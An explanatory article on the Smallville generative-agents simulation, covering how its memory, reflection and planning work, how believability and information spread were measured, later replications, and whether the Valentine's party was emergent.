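# Emergent social behaviour in generative agents: the Smallville simulation and how to interpret it

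## What was Smallville, and how did its agents decide what to do?

Smallville is a simulated town with 25 inhabitants that researchers at Stanford University and Google built and ran in 2023. It looks like a simple video game, with houses, a café, a bar, a park, a few shops and a college with a dormitory. The inhabitants are *generative agents*, meaning that a language model writes each character's actions and speech using a stored record of that character's experiences. Over two simulated days, they went to work, gossiped about a mayoral election and held a Valentine's Day party, although nobody had written a script for the group. How much this behaviour shows depends on how the agents work.

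Park, Morris and colleagues presented the town in *Generative Agents* (2023) at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. They wanted believable characters for games, for rehearsing difficult conversations, and for testing the design of an online community before real people join. Believability is a weaker goal than accuracy, because a character can convince an onlooker without doing what a real person would do in the same situation. The team also warns that describing agents as going places and doing things is shorthand, and that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

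Game designers had wanted such characters for about four decades and had mostly written their behaviour by hand. In The Sims, the 2000 household simulation that Smallville imitates, programmers specified in advance what a character can do and under what conditions. This approach fails when a character meets a situation the programmers did not foresee. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a reward, had produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2, but those games have a score to maximise, which small-town life lacks. Joon Sung Park says in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) that researchers had given up on the goal about ten years earlier because it was too difficult.

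Before Smallville, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 in *Social Simulacra* to fill a planned online forum with invented members. A designer typed in the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten sample members, and the system generated a thousand more, including trolls, along with their posts and replies. When people were shown pairs of conversations, one real and one generated, they mistook the generated one for the real one 41% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But a member who quarrelled with somebody on Monday had no record of it on Tuesday. Smallville was an attempt to give simulated people a record of their past.

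### A town made of text

A *large language model* is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers the text it is given, called the *prompt*. If the prompt describes a pharmacist who has just seen his son in the garden and asks what the pharmacist would say, the model produces a fitting line because its training text included many examples of fathers and sons. Most of Smallville's design follows from two limits. The model on its own retains nothing between prompts, so each prompt must include whatever a character should remember, and a prompt has a maximum length, called the *context window*.

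The model was gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* says it was the same model used in ChatGPT and lists its price as $0.002 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Park and colleagues used it because GPT-4 was then open to developers by invitation only. Simulating two days cost them thousands of dollars and took several days of computing. At the listed price, a thousand dollars buys half a billion tokens, which gives some idea of how often the program called the model. The model is now very old. OpenAI has scheduled even GPT-5, a much later model, for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

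The researchers wrote a one-paragraph biography for each agent. In his, John Lin is a shopkeeper at the town pharmacy who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and his son Eddy, a student of music theory, and he likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a separate memory, so John begins the first morning with ten memories. A *seed* is any text that the researchers put into an agent's memory before the run starts. It can also be an intention, such as one agent's wish to give a party.

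The model receives the map as text too. The program stores the town as a tree, in which the town contains houses, houses contain rooms and rooms contain objects. It turns each link into a sentence such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each agent has its own partial copy of the tree, which at the start covers its home, workplace and usual shops. The copy grows as the agent walks around, and it goes out of date for places the agent has left.

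When an agent acts, the program translates text back into changes in the game world. To decide where Eddy should take a short walk, it lists the areas Eddy knows and has the model choose one, then repeats this with the places inside the chosen area until the model selects the house garden. Ordinary game code then moves Eddy there. The program also prompts the model to determine how an action affects objects. For example, when Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, makes an espresso, the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

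A user can intervene while the simulation runs. If the user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes breakfast again. A user can also speak to an agent as its "inner voice", and the agent tends to treat the message as an order. When a user spoke to John this way and told him to run for office against Sam Moore, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

### One step of the simulation

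At every time step, the program runs each agent through the same loop. First, the game server sends the agent a description of all agents and objects within a preset visual range. The program records these observations as sentences in the agent's *memory stream*, a list written in ordinary language. Most entries are mundane, such as "Isabella is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty." Each entry includes the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it.

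The agent must then decide whether what it has just seen is a reason to change its plan for the day. In an example from Park and colleagues, John comes home early, at 4:56 in the afternoon, and sees Eddy out walking. The program searches John's memory stream with two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing, and has the model condense the results: Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition for class, and likes to walk in the garden when thinking about music. The program then assembles a prompt from a summary of John's character, the date and time, John's current activity, the sighting and the condensed background, ending with the question of whether John should react, and how. If John had only noticed an easel, he would most likely have carried on with what he was doing. In this case, the model outputs a suggestion that John could ask about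 the composition, and the program rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

To write the character summary, the program searches the memory stream for the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, then has the model summarise what it finds. The program refreshes the summary at intervals, so an agent's character can drift from its biography as new experiences accumulate.

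Since John's reaction involves another agent, a conversation follows. The program sends almost the same prompt again, but now asks what John would say, and the model returns a line in which John asks how the project is coming along. The program treats this remark like any other event Eddy perceives. It retrieves what Eddy remembers about John, adds the conversation so far, and requests a reply. The two prompts alternate until one of the agents ends the conversation. Park and colleagues mention a method that would take fewer calls to the model, which is to have it write the whole dialogue from one joint prompt. They did not use it, so each line in Smallville is based on the speaker's memories and the conversation so far, but not on the listener's private memories.

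### Which memories reach the prompt

An agent soon has far more memories than a prompt of 2023 could hold, and length is only part of the trouble. When the program summarised all of Isabella's experiences and then asked what she was passionate about, the answer was bland, something about collaborations and a clean café. With a selection of fitting memories she talked about making people feel welcome and about planning events such as the Valentine's party. So the program ranks all memories by a *retrieval score* and fills the prompt from the top:

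$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

In general form this is a weighted sum; Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It falls to about 0.89 after 24 hours and to 0.5 after almost six days. Each retrieval resets $h$ to zero, so a memory that the program often retrieves for prompts keeps a high recency score.

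The model rates the importance of each memory as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the program stores it. The rating prompt's examples are brushing one's teeth for a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance for a 10. The model gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8.

Relevance depends on a query, which is the question or situation at hand. A language model converts the query and each memory into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A memory's relevance is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's, treated as vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way.

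Added up raw, an importance of 8 would drown a cosine of 0.8. The program therefore rescales each component across the memories it is comparing, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. The formula stands in Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a simulation library that reproduces this step from the Smallville code:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

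*Generative Agents* (2023) includes a figure in which someone asks Isabella what she is looking forward to most. Her memory stream has entries about ordering decorations for the party, researching party ideas, and the refrigerator being idle. The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration, and each cell gives the raw value followed by the scaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
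|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering decorations | 10 | 0.951 → 0.67 | 6 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 2.47 |
| Researching party ideas | 30 | 0.860 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Refrigerator is idle | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only two memories, the refrigerator memory is left out, although it is the most recent of the three, and Isabella answers that she is looking forward to her party. The raw recency scores differ by less than 0.14, but scaling stretches them across the whole range from 0 to 1, so a gap of 29 hours counts as much as the gap between the least and most important memories on the list. In a two-day run, recency therefore matters more than the slow decay factor of 0.995 suggests. At the next retrieval, the refrigerator memory loses its only advantage, because the program has just retrieved the two party memories.

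The scheme is still in use, although the context limit that made it necessary no longer applies. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, with a context window of 128,000 tokens, before the end of 2023. Students in Stanford CS 222 still rebuild the same three components for *Assignment 1*, using a later model, gpt-4o-mini. Mesa-LLM keeps the decay of 0.995, though it does not yet implement relevance. Even when every entry fits in the window, irrelevant ones can still distract the model.

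### Reflection and planning

Even with good retrieval, agents still failed in two ways. When asked to choose one person he knew to spend an hour with, Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, chose his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang because he had run into him most often, though only in passing. Maria would have been a better choice because she, like Klaus, works long hours on her own research. But Klaus could only recognise that shared interest by drawing a conclusion from many observations, since no single observation contained it.

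*Reflection* supplies such conclusions. It begins when the importance ratings of an agent's recent events add up to more than 150 (nineteen events rated 8, for example), which in practice happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the agent's 100 latest entries and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that those entries could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It then uses each question as a retrieval query, gives the model the results as a numbered list, and asks it to infer five insights and cite the statements behind each one. For one insight, that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, the model cited statements 1, 2, 8 and 15.

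The program stores the insight as a new memory with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, forming a tree with observations as its leaves and increasingly general ideas above them. With reflection switched on, Klaus chose Maria. The pointers let a researcher check where a belief came from, but no step in the design checks whether the belief follows from its evidence. The program uses the same criteria to select memories for the prompt, whether they are mistaken reflections or things the agent saw.

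The other failure concerned time. Given Klaus's background and the hour, the model had him eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1, though each answer was sensible on its own. *Planning* keeps an agent's actions consistent over time. The program gives the model the agent's summary, an account of the previous day and the start of a numbered list of today's plan "in broad strokes", which the model completes with five to eight items. Eddy's list has classes from 10, composition from 1 to 5, dinner at 5:30 and bed by 11. The program has the model break this into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, such as a light snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. It fills in the fine detail only for the near future, because a chance meeting can change the rest of the day.

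Agents also store their plans in the memory stream, so they can retrieve them later. With a plan, Klaus eats lunch only once, at noon in the café with a book, then works in the library at 1 and walks in the park at 3. Human judges rated the agents' answers as less believable when the agents lacked reflection, and even less believable when they also lacked planning.

### How a sentence travels from one agent to another

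On his way out one morning, Eddy tells John that he is having a lot of fun working on a new composition for class, which is due this week. Like everything John perceives, this becomes an entry in his memory stream, with a time and an importance rating. Mei gets up soon afterwards and asks whether Eddy has left for school. The entry scores highly because it is about Eddy and only minutes old, so it is included in the prompt for John's reply. John tells her that Eddy is working on a composition and enjoying it. Mei now has the news in her own stream without having spoken to Eddy, and she can pass it on at the college.

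In the dialogue that Park and colleagues print, Eddy mentions the deadline to John, but John leaves it out when he passes the news to Mei. Such losses are typical of the mechanism because the model writes a new sentence for John from whatever memories are retrieved, rather than repeating Eddy's. News can therefore shrink or change with each retelling, as gossip does among people.

An agent's memories can reach another agent only through conversation. Agents can observe each other within visual range, and all 25 draw on the general knowledge of the same language model, but they share no memory and cannot read each other's memory streams. For news to spread, two agents have to come near each other, and the model has to have them talk instead of continuing with their plans. Retrieval has to bring up the news for the speaker, the model has to put it into words, and retrieval later has to find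 it again for the listener. Any of these steps can fail. "We didn't design anything at a societal level," Park told Stanford HAI. Each successful step leaves a dated entry, so the researchers could later look up which conversation had brought the news to whom.

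## What did the 25 agents do, and how was it measured?

Joon Sung Park and his co-authors evaluated Smallville in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they interviewed agents one at a time and asked 100 judges how convincing the answers were. They also ran the whole town once, for two game days, and counted what happened.

### Interviews with single agents

The interview in *Generative Agents* had 25 questions, five for each of five abilities. Agents had to describe themselves, recall people and events ("Who is running for mayor?"), say what they would be doing at ten the next morning, and react to a surprise such as a burning breakfast. For the last five questions, they had to take a more general view of other people, for instance by naming the recent acquaintance they would most like to spend time with.

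After running the agents for two simulated days with the complete architecture, the researchers collected five answers to each question. One came from the full version. Three came from *ablations*, versions that lack some component: one had no access to reflections, one had no access to reflections or plans, and one had no access to anything in the memory stream, which is roughly how researchers had used language models as characters until then. The fifth came from a crowdworker, a person hired online for a small task, who had watched a replay of the agent's two days and inspected its memories. Each judge watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent, saw one question from each category, and ranked the five answers from most to least believable.

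The team turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which Xbox Live uses to rate players from their game results. It gives each version a rating μ and a standard deviation σ. The last column below, which is not from the paper, estimates how often a judge would prefer the full version to the one in that row. The calculation follows shortly.

| Version | μ | σ | Full version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
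| Full architecture | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory at all | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

In a test on the raw ranks, every pair of versions differed significantly (p < 0.001) except the bottom two, which were the people who had studied an agent's memories and the model that had no memories to use. Judges found these two about equally unconvincing. This probably reflects the particular workers hired more than people in general. The team hired one worker per agent, and four of the 25 sets of answers were so poor that other workers had to redo them. Park and colleagues describe the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence and do not claim to have beaten a skilled human writer.

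The ablations were cumulative, with each version losing another component in addition to those already removed. No version lost planning but kept reflection, so the experiment measures the value of planning only for agents that cannot reflect. The largest drop in believability, from 25.64 to 21.21, came at the last step, when the agent lost its plain observations. Most of the gain over a bare language model thus came from letting the model look up what had happened to the character.

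### Why the effect size of 8.16 misleads

Park and colleagues also report a Cohen's d of 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", for the gap between the full version and the one without memory. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual observations. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. At 8, the two sets of observations would almost never overlap, and hardly any judge would have preferred an answer from the version without memory.

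The σ in the table, however, measures uncertainty about each rating, not the spread of the judgments. Microsoft, which developed TrueSkill, explains μ as the system's estimate of a player's skill and σ as the uncertainty in that estimate. A new player starts with a σ of 8.333, according to *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020), and σ shrinks as results come in. Dividing by σ therefore reflects how precisely the 100 judges determined the ratings. With more judges, σ would shrink further and d would grow, even if people disagreed about the answers just as much. The published ratings also do not yield a d of 8.16, since the gap of 8.68 divided by the pooled σ is about 12.

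A more useful figure is the chance that a judge prefers one version to another. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around the player's skill, with a standard deviation β. The TrueSkill documentation includes code for the resulting probability, which for two players amounts to

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

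where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By default β is half the starting σ, as *Skill Issues* (2024), an analysis of rating systems for a shooting game, notes. That makes it about 4.17. Park's team probably kept the defaults, since the five ratings average 25.3 and the default starting rating is 25. For the full version against the one without memory, the formula then gives Φ(8.68 / 5.98) = Φ(1.45), or about 93%. For the full version against the one without reflection, it gives Φ(0.50), or about 69%, where 50% would be a coin toss.

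Memory made a very large difference, about two standard deviations if the difference is divided by β. Reflection made a moderate difference, since judges would still prefer the agent without it about three times in ten.

### Two days in the town

For the other evaluation, the researchers tracked two pieces of news. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez knew about her Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe. After two game days, the team asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party and who was running. Counting Isabella and Sam, thirteen (52%) knew about the party and eight (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy.

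A language model can easily answer "yes" without any basis, so the researchers searched the memory stream of every agent that said yes for the conversation in which it had heard the news. They found one in every case. They did not check the "no" answers this way, and some may have been wrong, so the news may have reached more agents than the count shows. The painter Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy, but said in his interview that he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom Moreno remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was unsure whether there was a party, because retrieval had brought up one memory and missed another.

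To measure acquaintance, the researchers asked each agent about every other one ("Do you know of Maria Lopez?"), once at the start and once at the end. They counted a pair as connected if both said yes. The density of the resulting network is the share of possible pairs that are connected:

$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Here |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of connected pairs. Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. The team again checked the answers against the memory streams and found that 6 of 453 (1.3%) were hallucinated, meaning that the agent claimed to know someone it had no memory of. The measure counts slight acquaintances the same as close relationships. Sam and the photographer Latoya Williams, who met on a walk in the park andventured no further than a later chat about her project, count as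 much as a married couple. In a town with one café and one park, two days are enough for most people to run into each other once, so the density shows little more than that the agents had met.

The party required agents to act on news as well as hear it. Isabella invited friends and customers when she saw them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café. Maria, a regular customer, agreed to help. Her biography includes a crush on Klaus, and that night she asked him to come with her. Five of the twelve agents who had heard of the party were at the café at five o'clock on Valentine's Day.

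The researchers interviewed the seven agents who stayed away. Three named a conflict; Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in coming, but they had made no plan to attend that day, even though the invitation was in their memory streams.

### What went wrong

Some of the agents' mistakes came from missing physical rules that people take for granted. The shops closed around five, but a few agents went in afterwards. The college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, and agents walked in while someone was using it, presumably because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several. Park's team suggests that a better description, such as "one-person bathroom", would fix this. Agents also chose less suitable places as they learned about more of them. Many at first had lunch at the café, but some later began to have it at the bar, which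 the designers had intended for the evening.

Agents seldom invented whole events, but they did embellish what they knew. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, though they had never discussed one. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Her error came from the language model's training data, which included text about the economist of the same name.

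The agents were also too agreeable. Mei ended conversations with her husband by saying it had been good talking to him as always. Other agents suggested that Isabella turn her party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely said no, although neither idea suited her character. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests helpfully. If they are right, this also affects how to interpret the counts, because agents that rarely decline spread news and invitations easily, and a polite "I'd love to come" is weak evidence that an agent will attend. This is consistent with the four agents who expressed interest in the party but didn't come.

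### What one run cannot show

The researchers removed components only for the interviews. Every ablated version answered from memories that the full version had gathered, and no town ever ran without reflection or planning. The researchers chose this design because separate simulations would have drifted into different states, making the answers hard to compare. They add that the true differences are probably larger, since an agent without reflection would also have spent the two simulated days differently. That is plausible for believability, but it leaves open whether the party could have happened without reflection.

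A much simpler model produces similar figures. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the agents with two formulas, one for the chance that an agent passes on the invitation and one for the chance that it attends. He fitted both to answers from the language model DeepSeek and ran them on an invented network of 25 agents. When each agent had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 came, compared with 13 and 5 in Smallville. The match depends on the assumed network. The news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. Itkin did not rerun the Smallville simulation, but his result suggests that the number of agents who hear the news depends heavily on who meets whom, and it gives no sign that reaching 13 requires an elaborate memory.

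Park's team reports one two-day run, which is understandable given the cost. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run from the same biographies could have gone differently, and we can't tell from a single run by how much. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls relying on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work in the field. In that study, the researchers ran a simulated online forum 30 times with the same settings and different random numbers to put a margin of error on each result.

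The 25 agents can't be treated as 25 separate runs, because they heard about the party from one another. If Isabella had stayed at home on the 13th, all twelve of the agents who heard about it might have missed the news. The 52% who knew of the party therefore can't be given a standard error of 10 percentage points, as it could if the agents were independent, like respondents in a poll.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how far conversation changes agents that start out the same. They made eight copies of one model, gave them private briefings about a budget decision and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies filled in an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefings but never talked.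 Copies that used the same number of model calls to write to themselves shifted about three quarters as much, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant, so much of the change may come from accumulated text rather than from interaction. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one observation, however many agents it contains. That conclusion applies to Smallville even if the agents' personalities didn't change, because the agents share a history, so the 2023 experiment provides only one observation of a party.

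### Running the town again

Two years later, in *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the same 25 characters on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, to study how fear of disease affects social life. They simulated 13 February three times and split each simulation in two just before midnight. In one branch, the agents read a newspaper article about a swine flu epidemic before planning the next day; in the other, they planned without it. This produced six versions of Valentine's Day in three matched pairs.

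| 14 February | No news (runs 1, 2, 3) | Flu news (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew of the party | 13, 12, 13 | 13, 8, 11 |
| Agents at the café, 5–7 p.m. | 8, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Conversations in the town | 153, 125, 150 | 75, 83, 63 |

The branches without news come closest to repeating the 2023 run. Twelve or thirteen agents knew of the party, against thirteen before, and six to eight came, against five, so the original result was evidently not a fluke. The repetition is not exact, though, because Choi and colleagues changed the software as well as the model. They had found that the model's output was often invalid, in which case the program fell back on a fixed choice such as going to the park. They also found that the original yes-or-no decision about starting a conversation was too sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they replaced it with a probability. To count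 who knew of the party, they read the agents' memories directly instead of using the original interview method, which often omitted critical information. That omission is another reason to think that the 2023 interviews undercounted what agents knew.

The café was nearly empty after the flu news. In two of the three runs Isabella postponed the party herself, and the agents who turned up there came for other reasons or had not heard. In the first run, thirteen agents knew of the party in both branches, but eight came without the flu news and one came with it, so lack of information does not explain the drop. Agents also spent 73% less time in the café, park, bar and shops. To see whether any bad news would have the same effect, the researchers added one run with a similar article about type 2 diabetes, which is not infectious. Seven agents attended, and Isabella planned to use the party to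 raise awareness of diabetes.

The difference between the branches is large and goes the same way in every pair, but with only three pairs, an exact paired test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25. The prompt also pushed the agents with news in the expected direction. It told the model to think through how the news might shape the character's social interactions and daily activities, and it added that a few neighbours had seemed unwell lately. The prompt for the agents without news included neither. The experiment shows that a strong hint in every agent's plan can change what the whole town does, but not how the agents would have reacted to a newspaper that was just lying on the café counter.

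With weaker models, an event like the party can fail altogether. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, used the same kind of architecture and the Smallville map for smaller events with four to eight agents. In one, Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting at her café on 14 February, but she invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and no one came. The researchers then trained the model on the decisions human annotators had preferred at each step of other simulated events. After the training, Isabella told others about the tasting, they passed it on, and most of the participants attended. Gao and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration, but it fits their wider measurements. For one of the models, the share of time agents spent coordinating events rose from 8% before training to 36% after.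 The agents had the memory stream, reflection and planning both times, so the improvement came from the language model.

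## Was the Valentine's party emergent?

People who argue about Smallville use "emergent" in three ways. For Park's team, it means *unscripted behaviour*. *Generative Agents* calls the spread of news, the new acquaintances and the party "emergent rather than pre-programmed" because nobody wrote them out in advance. Philosophers have a stricter notion, *weak emergence*, which is a group-level pattern that follows from the parts and their interactions but can be found only by running the system. Many critics use the word to ask whether the agents' interaction produced the behaviour, or whether the language model's training and the researchers' prompts already contained it.

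The party was clearly unscripted, and some of what happened around it was weakly emergent. The 2023 experiment did not test how much interaction between the agents added, so that is harder to judge.

### What the researchers supplied

According to the abstract, the agents started from "a single user-specified notion", that one agent wants to throw a party. But the body of the paper names two seeds, Isabella's intention to throw the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. Isabella's intention included the date, the hours (5 to 7 p.m.) and the café. Park and colleagues describe this intention without printing its wording. If it said "invite everyone to a party" rather than just "plan a party", Isabella didn't have to come up with the idea of inviting people.

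Other starting conditions helped the party happen, though they didn't mention it. According to their biographies, about 50 pairs of agents already knew each other at the start. Isabella also worked at the café where many agents had lunch, so she often met potential guests.

| Part of the story | Supplied before the run | Decided during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The party | Isabella's intention, with date, hours and café | Isabella acted on it and spent an afternoon decorating |
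| The news | About 50 acquainted pairs; a host who works at the café | Who told whom, until twelve others knew |
| The help | Nothing that the paper mentions | Isabella asked Maria to help decorate, and Maria agreed |
| The date | Maria's crush on Klaus | Maria invited Klaus, and he accepted |
| The attendance | Nothing that the paper mentions | Five agents came; seven who had heard stayed away |

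Park's team bases its claim on the last column and on how easily the plan could have failed. Isabella might not have acted on her intention or might have forgotten to tell anyone, and the guests might have forgotten the invitation or decided not to go. In a conventional game, a designer would have to script tens of characters by hand to produce such a party, while in Smallville it was enough to tell one of them. The team compares the agents to animated Disney characters, so calling the party "emergent" isn't a claim about whether they really wanted one.

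The argument from many points of failure is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on how likely each failure was. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of succeeding, all ten succeed about 60% of the time; at 70% per step, they do so about 3% of the time. Nobody measured these rates in 2023, but they were probably high, because the model rarely declines a suggestion. The party also didn't need every guest to come. If twelve agents know about a party and each independently has a 40% chance of coming, the chance that nobody comes is only 0.2%, so some guests were almost certain to come once a dozen agents had heard. The party was most vulnerable at the beginning, when everything depended on Isabella. The coffee tasting simulated by Gao and colleagues failed at that point because their Isabella invited nobody.

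### Was it weakly emergent?

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed weak emergence in 1997. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation is a short example. Households from two groups live on a grid like a chessboard. A household stays where it is if at least, say, a third of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise it moves to a free square. Each move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods, which can prompt other households to move. The grid usually ends up far more segregated than any household required. Segregation isn't written into any of the rules, and one has to play out the moves to see the final map.

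The party differs from this because one agent had the group result as its goal from the start, so the fact that the party took place is a poor example of weak emergence. The route the news took and the growth of the acquaintance network are better examples, because no agent was aiming at either. Nobody could have told from the 25 biographies that Rajiv would hear about Sam's candidacy, or that thirteen agents would know about the party. Itkin's two formulas roughly matched the party totals, but they don't count against this, because Itkin still had to run them on a network.

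Weak emergence is also a fairly easy standard to meet. You usually have to run even a single language model to find out how it will respond to a long prompt. Showing that the outcome was socially emergent therefore requires showing that it came from the interaction between agents, as well as that it was hard to predict.

### Did the interaction add anything?

If someone had asked gpt-3.5-turbo for a short story about Isabella, a café worker who wants to throw a Valentine's party, and Maria, who has a crush on Klaus, it would very probably have included invitations, decorations and Maria nervously asking Klaus to come. Stories like this are common in the text that language models learn from. These events, the most charming in Smallville, are therefore the weakest evidence that interaction between the agents mattered.

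The conversations that the researchers traced in the memory streams are better evidence. The model can't have learned from its training that Isabella Rodriguez was giving a party at Hobbs Cafe, so this information must have travelled from agent to agent.

The mishaps are also easier to explain if each agent acts on its own incomplete memory. A single writer inventing the whole story would have little reason to include Tom's doubt about whether the party existed, or guests who express interest and then make no plan to come. Most likely, training supplied the habits (hosts invite people, friends pass on news, people ask out their crushes), and the run determined which agents knew what and where they went.

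To measure the two contributions, researchers would have to remove some of the interaction from a running society and see what remains, which Park's team did not do. The company Altera ran such a test in *Project Sid*, its 2024 study of agents in the video game Minecraft. Agents living together in a village took up different jobs, such as farming or guarding, and kept to them. When the researchers removed the component that agents use to perceive and interpret one another, no lasting division of labour developed. This links the division of labour to the agents' awareness of each other, which counting farmers and guards alone could not do.

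A useful comparison for Smallville would be to have a language model write the two days for all 25 characters from a single prompt, starting from the same biographies. Anything that appeared in both that account and the simulation could be explained without interaction between the agents. Forbidding conversation in the simulation would be uninformative, since the news could not spread at all.

### How often prompts give the result away

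Critics have better data on simulations in general than on Smallville. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out six conditions for a credible simulation of human society. Agents should differ from one another (Profile), respond to one another (Interaction) and remember what happened (Memory). The prompts should not push the agents towards the expected result (Minimal-Control), the agents should be unable to tell which experiment they are in (Unawareness), and the researchers should compare the outcome with data on real people (Realism). In the September 2026 version, the team applied these conditions to 576 studies from 350 papers and found that 91.1% broke at least one.

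To test Unawareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent language models and asked what the experiment was about. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may produce the textbook result, much as human volunteers sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants.

As a test of Minimal-Control, six models checked the prompts for steering and found it in 50.6% of them. One study of fake news, for instance, had instructed its agents to display confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. This figure is the less reliable of the two because the models disagreed with each other: Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% of the simulations and GPT-5.6 only 28%. Their agreement with human reviewers was moderate, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.49 (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). The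 models often counted assigned personality traits as steering, while the human reviewers accepted them as a way to create a varied population.

Zhou and colleagues classed ten of the studies as open-ended agent societies, which researchers run to see what happens without targeting a single phenomenon. In this group, 37.5% of the studies were free of steering, models failed to recognise 87.5%, and none had checked its results against human data. The percentages exclude studies with missing information. The first two are multiples of one eighth, so they probably represent three and seven studies out of eight.

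It is unclear whether the 2023 experiment is one of the ten. The audit gives a "Smallville sandbox society" as an example of the group but doesn't name the paper, which could be a later study set in the same town. In the 2025 version, however, the team assessed *Generative Agents* by name, and it was one of four papers out of 32 to meet all six conditions. The pass on Realism seems generous, because the paper's only human comparison was with the crowdworkers and it used no data on how news or invitations spread in a real town.

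The pass on Unawareness is easier to understand, since Smallville contains no famous experiment for a model to recognise. But a model can still have learned how a Valentine's party usually goes, which the audit does not measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest using language models trained only on old texts, so that the training data excludes later experiments. This would exclude Schelling's model, but the old texts would still describe Valentine's parties.

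### Two experiments without the hints

The team also repeated five published experiments under its own conditions, and two of them show how different the results can be.

The first concerned social balance, a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider about relationships among three people. A trio is balanced if, for example, all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. In the original experiment, an agent was told in its prompt who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. When Zhou and colleagues repeated this setup, 60.7% of the trios ended up balanced, and agents frequently cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the researchers then gave the agents different personalities and had them work out the relationships from conversation, the balanced share fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who disliked each other would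 typically remark on the problem and stay friends with both.

Adding conversation alone had almost no effect. The drop came when the researchers also varied the personalities and concealed the theory. Part of the drop may still come from a change in measurement, because the new version replaced the choice between "positive" and "negative" with free descriptions, which a program then scored for sentiment.

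The other experiment was about how social networks grow. Newcomers joined one at a time and chose members to befriend. The original prompt listed how many friends each member had, and a few members ended up with far more than the rest. In the new version, newcomers did not see these numbers, but chatted with every member and chose friends based on their impressions. With 300 agents and five runs, the same lopsided pattern appeared, and its statistical shape did not differ measurably from the original.

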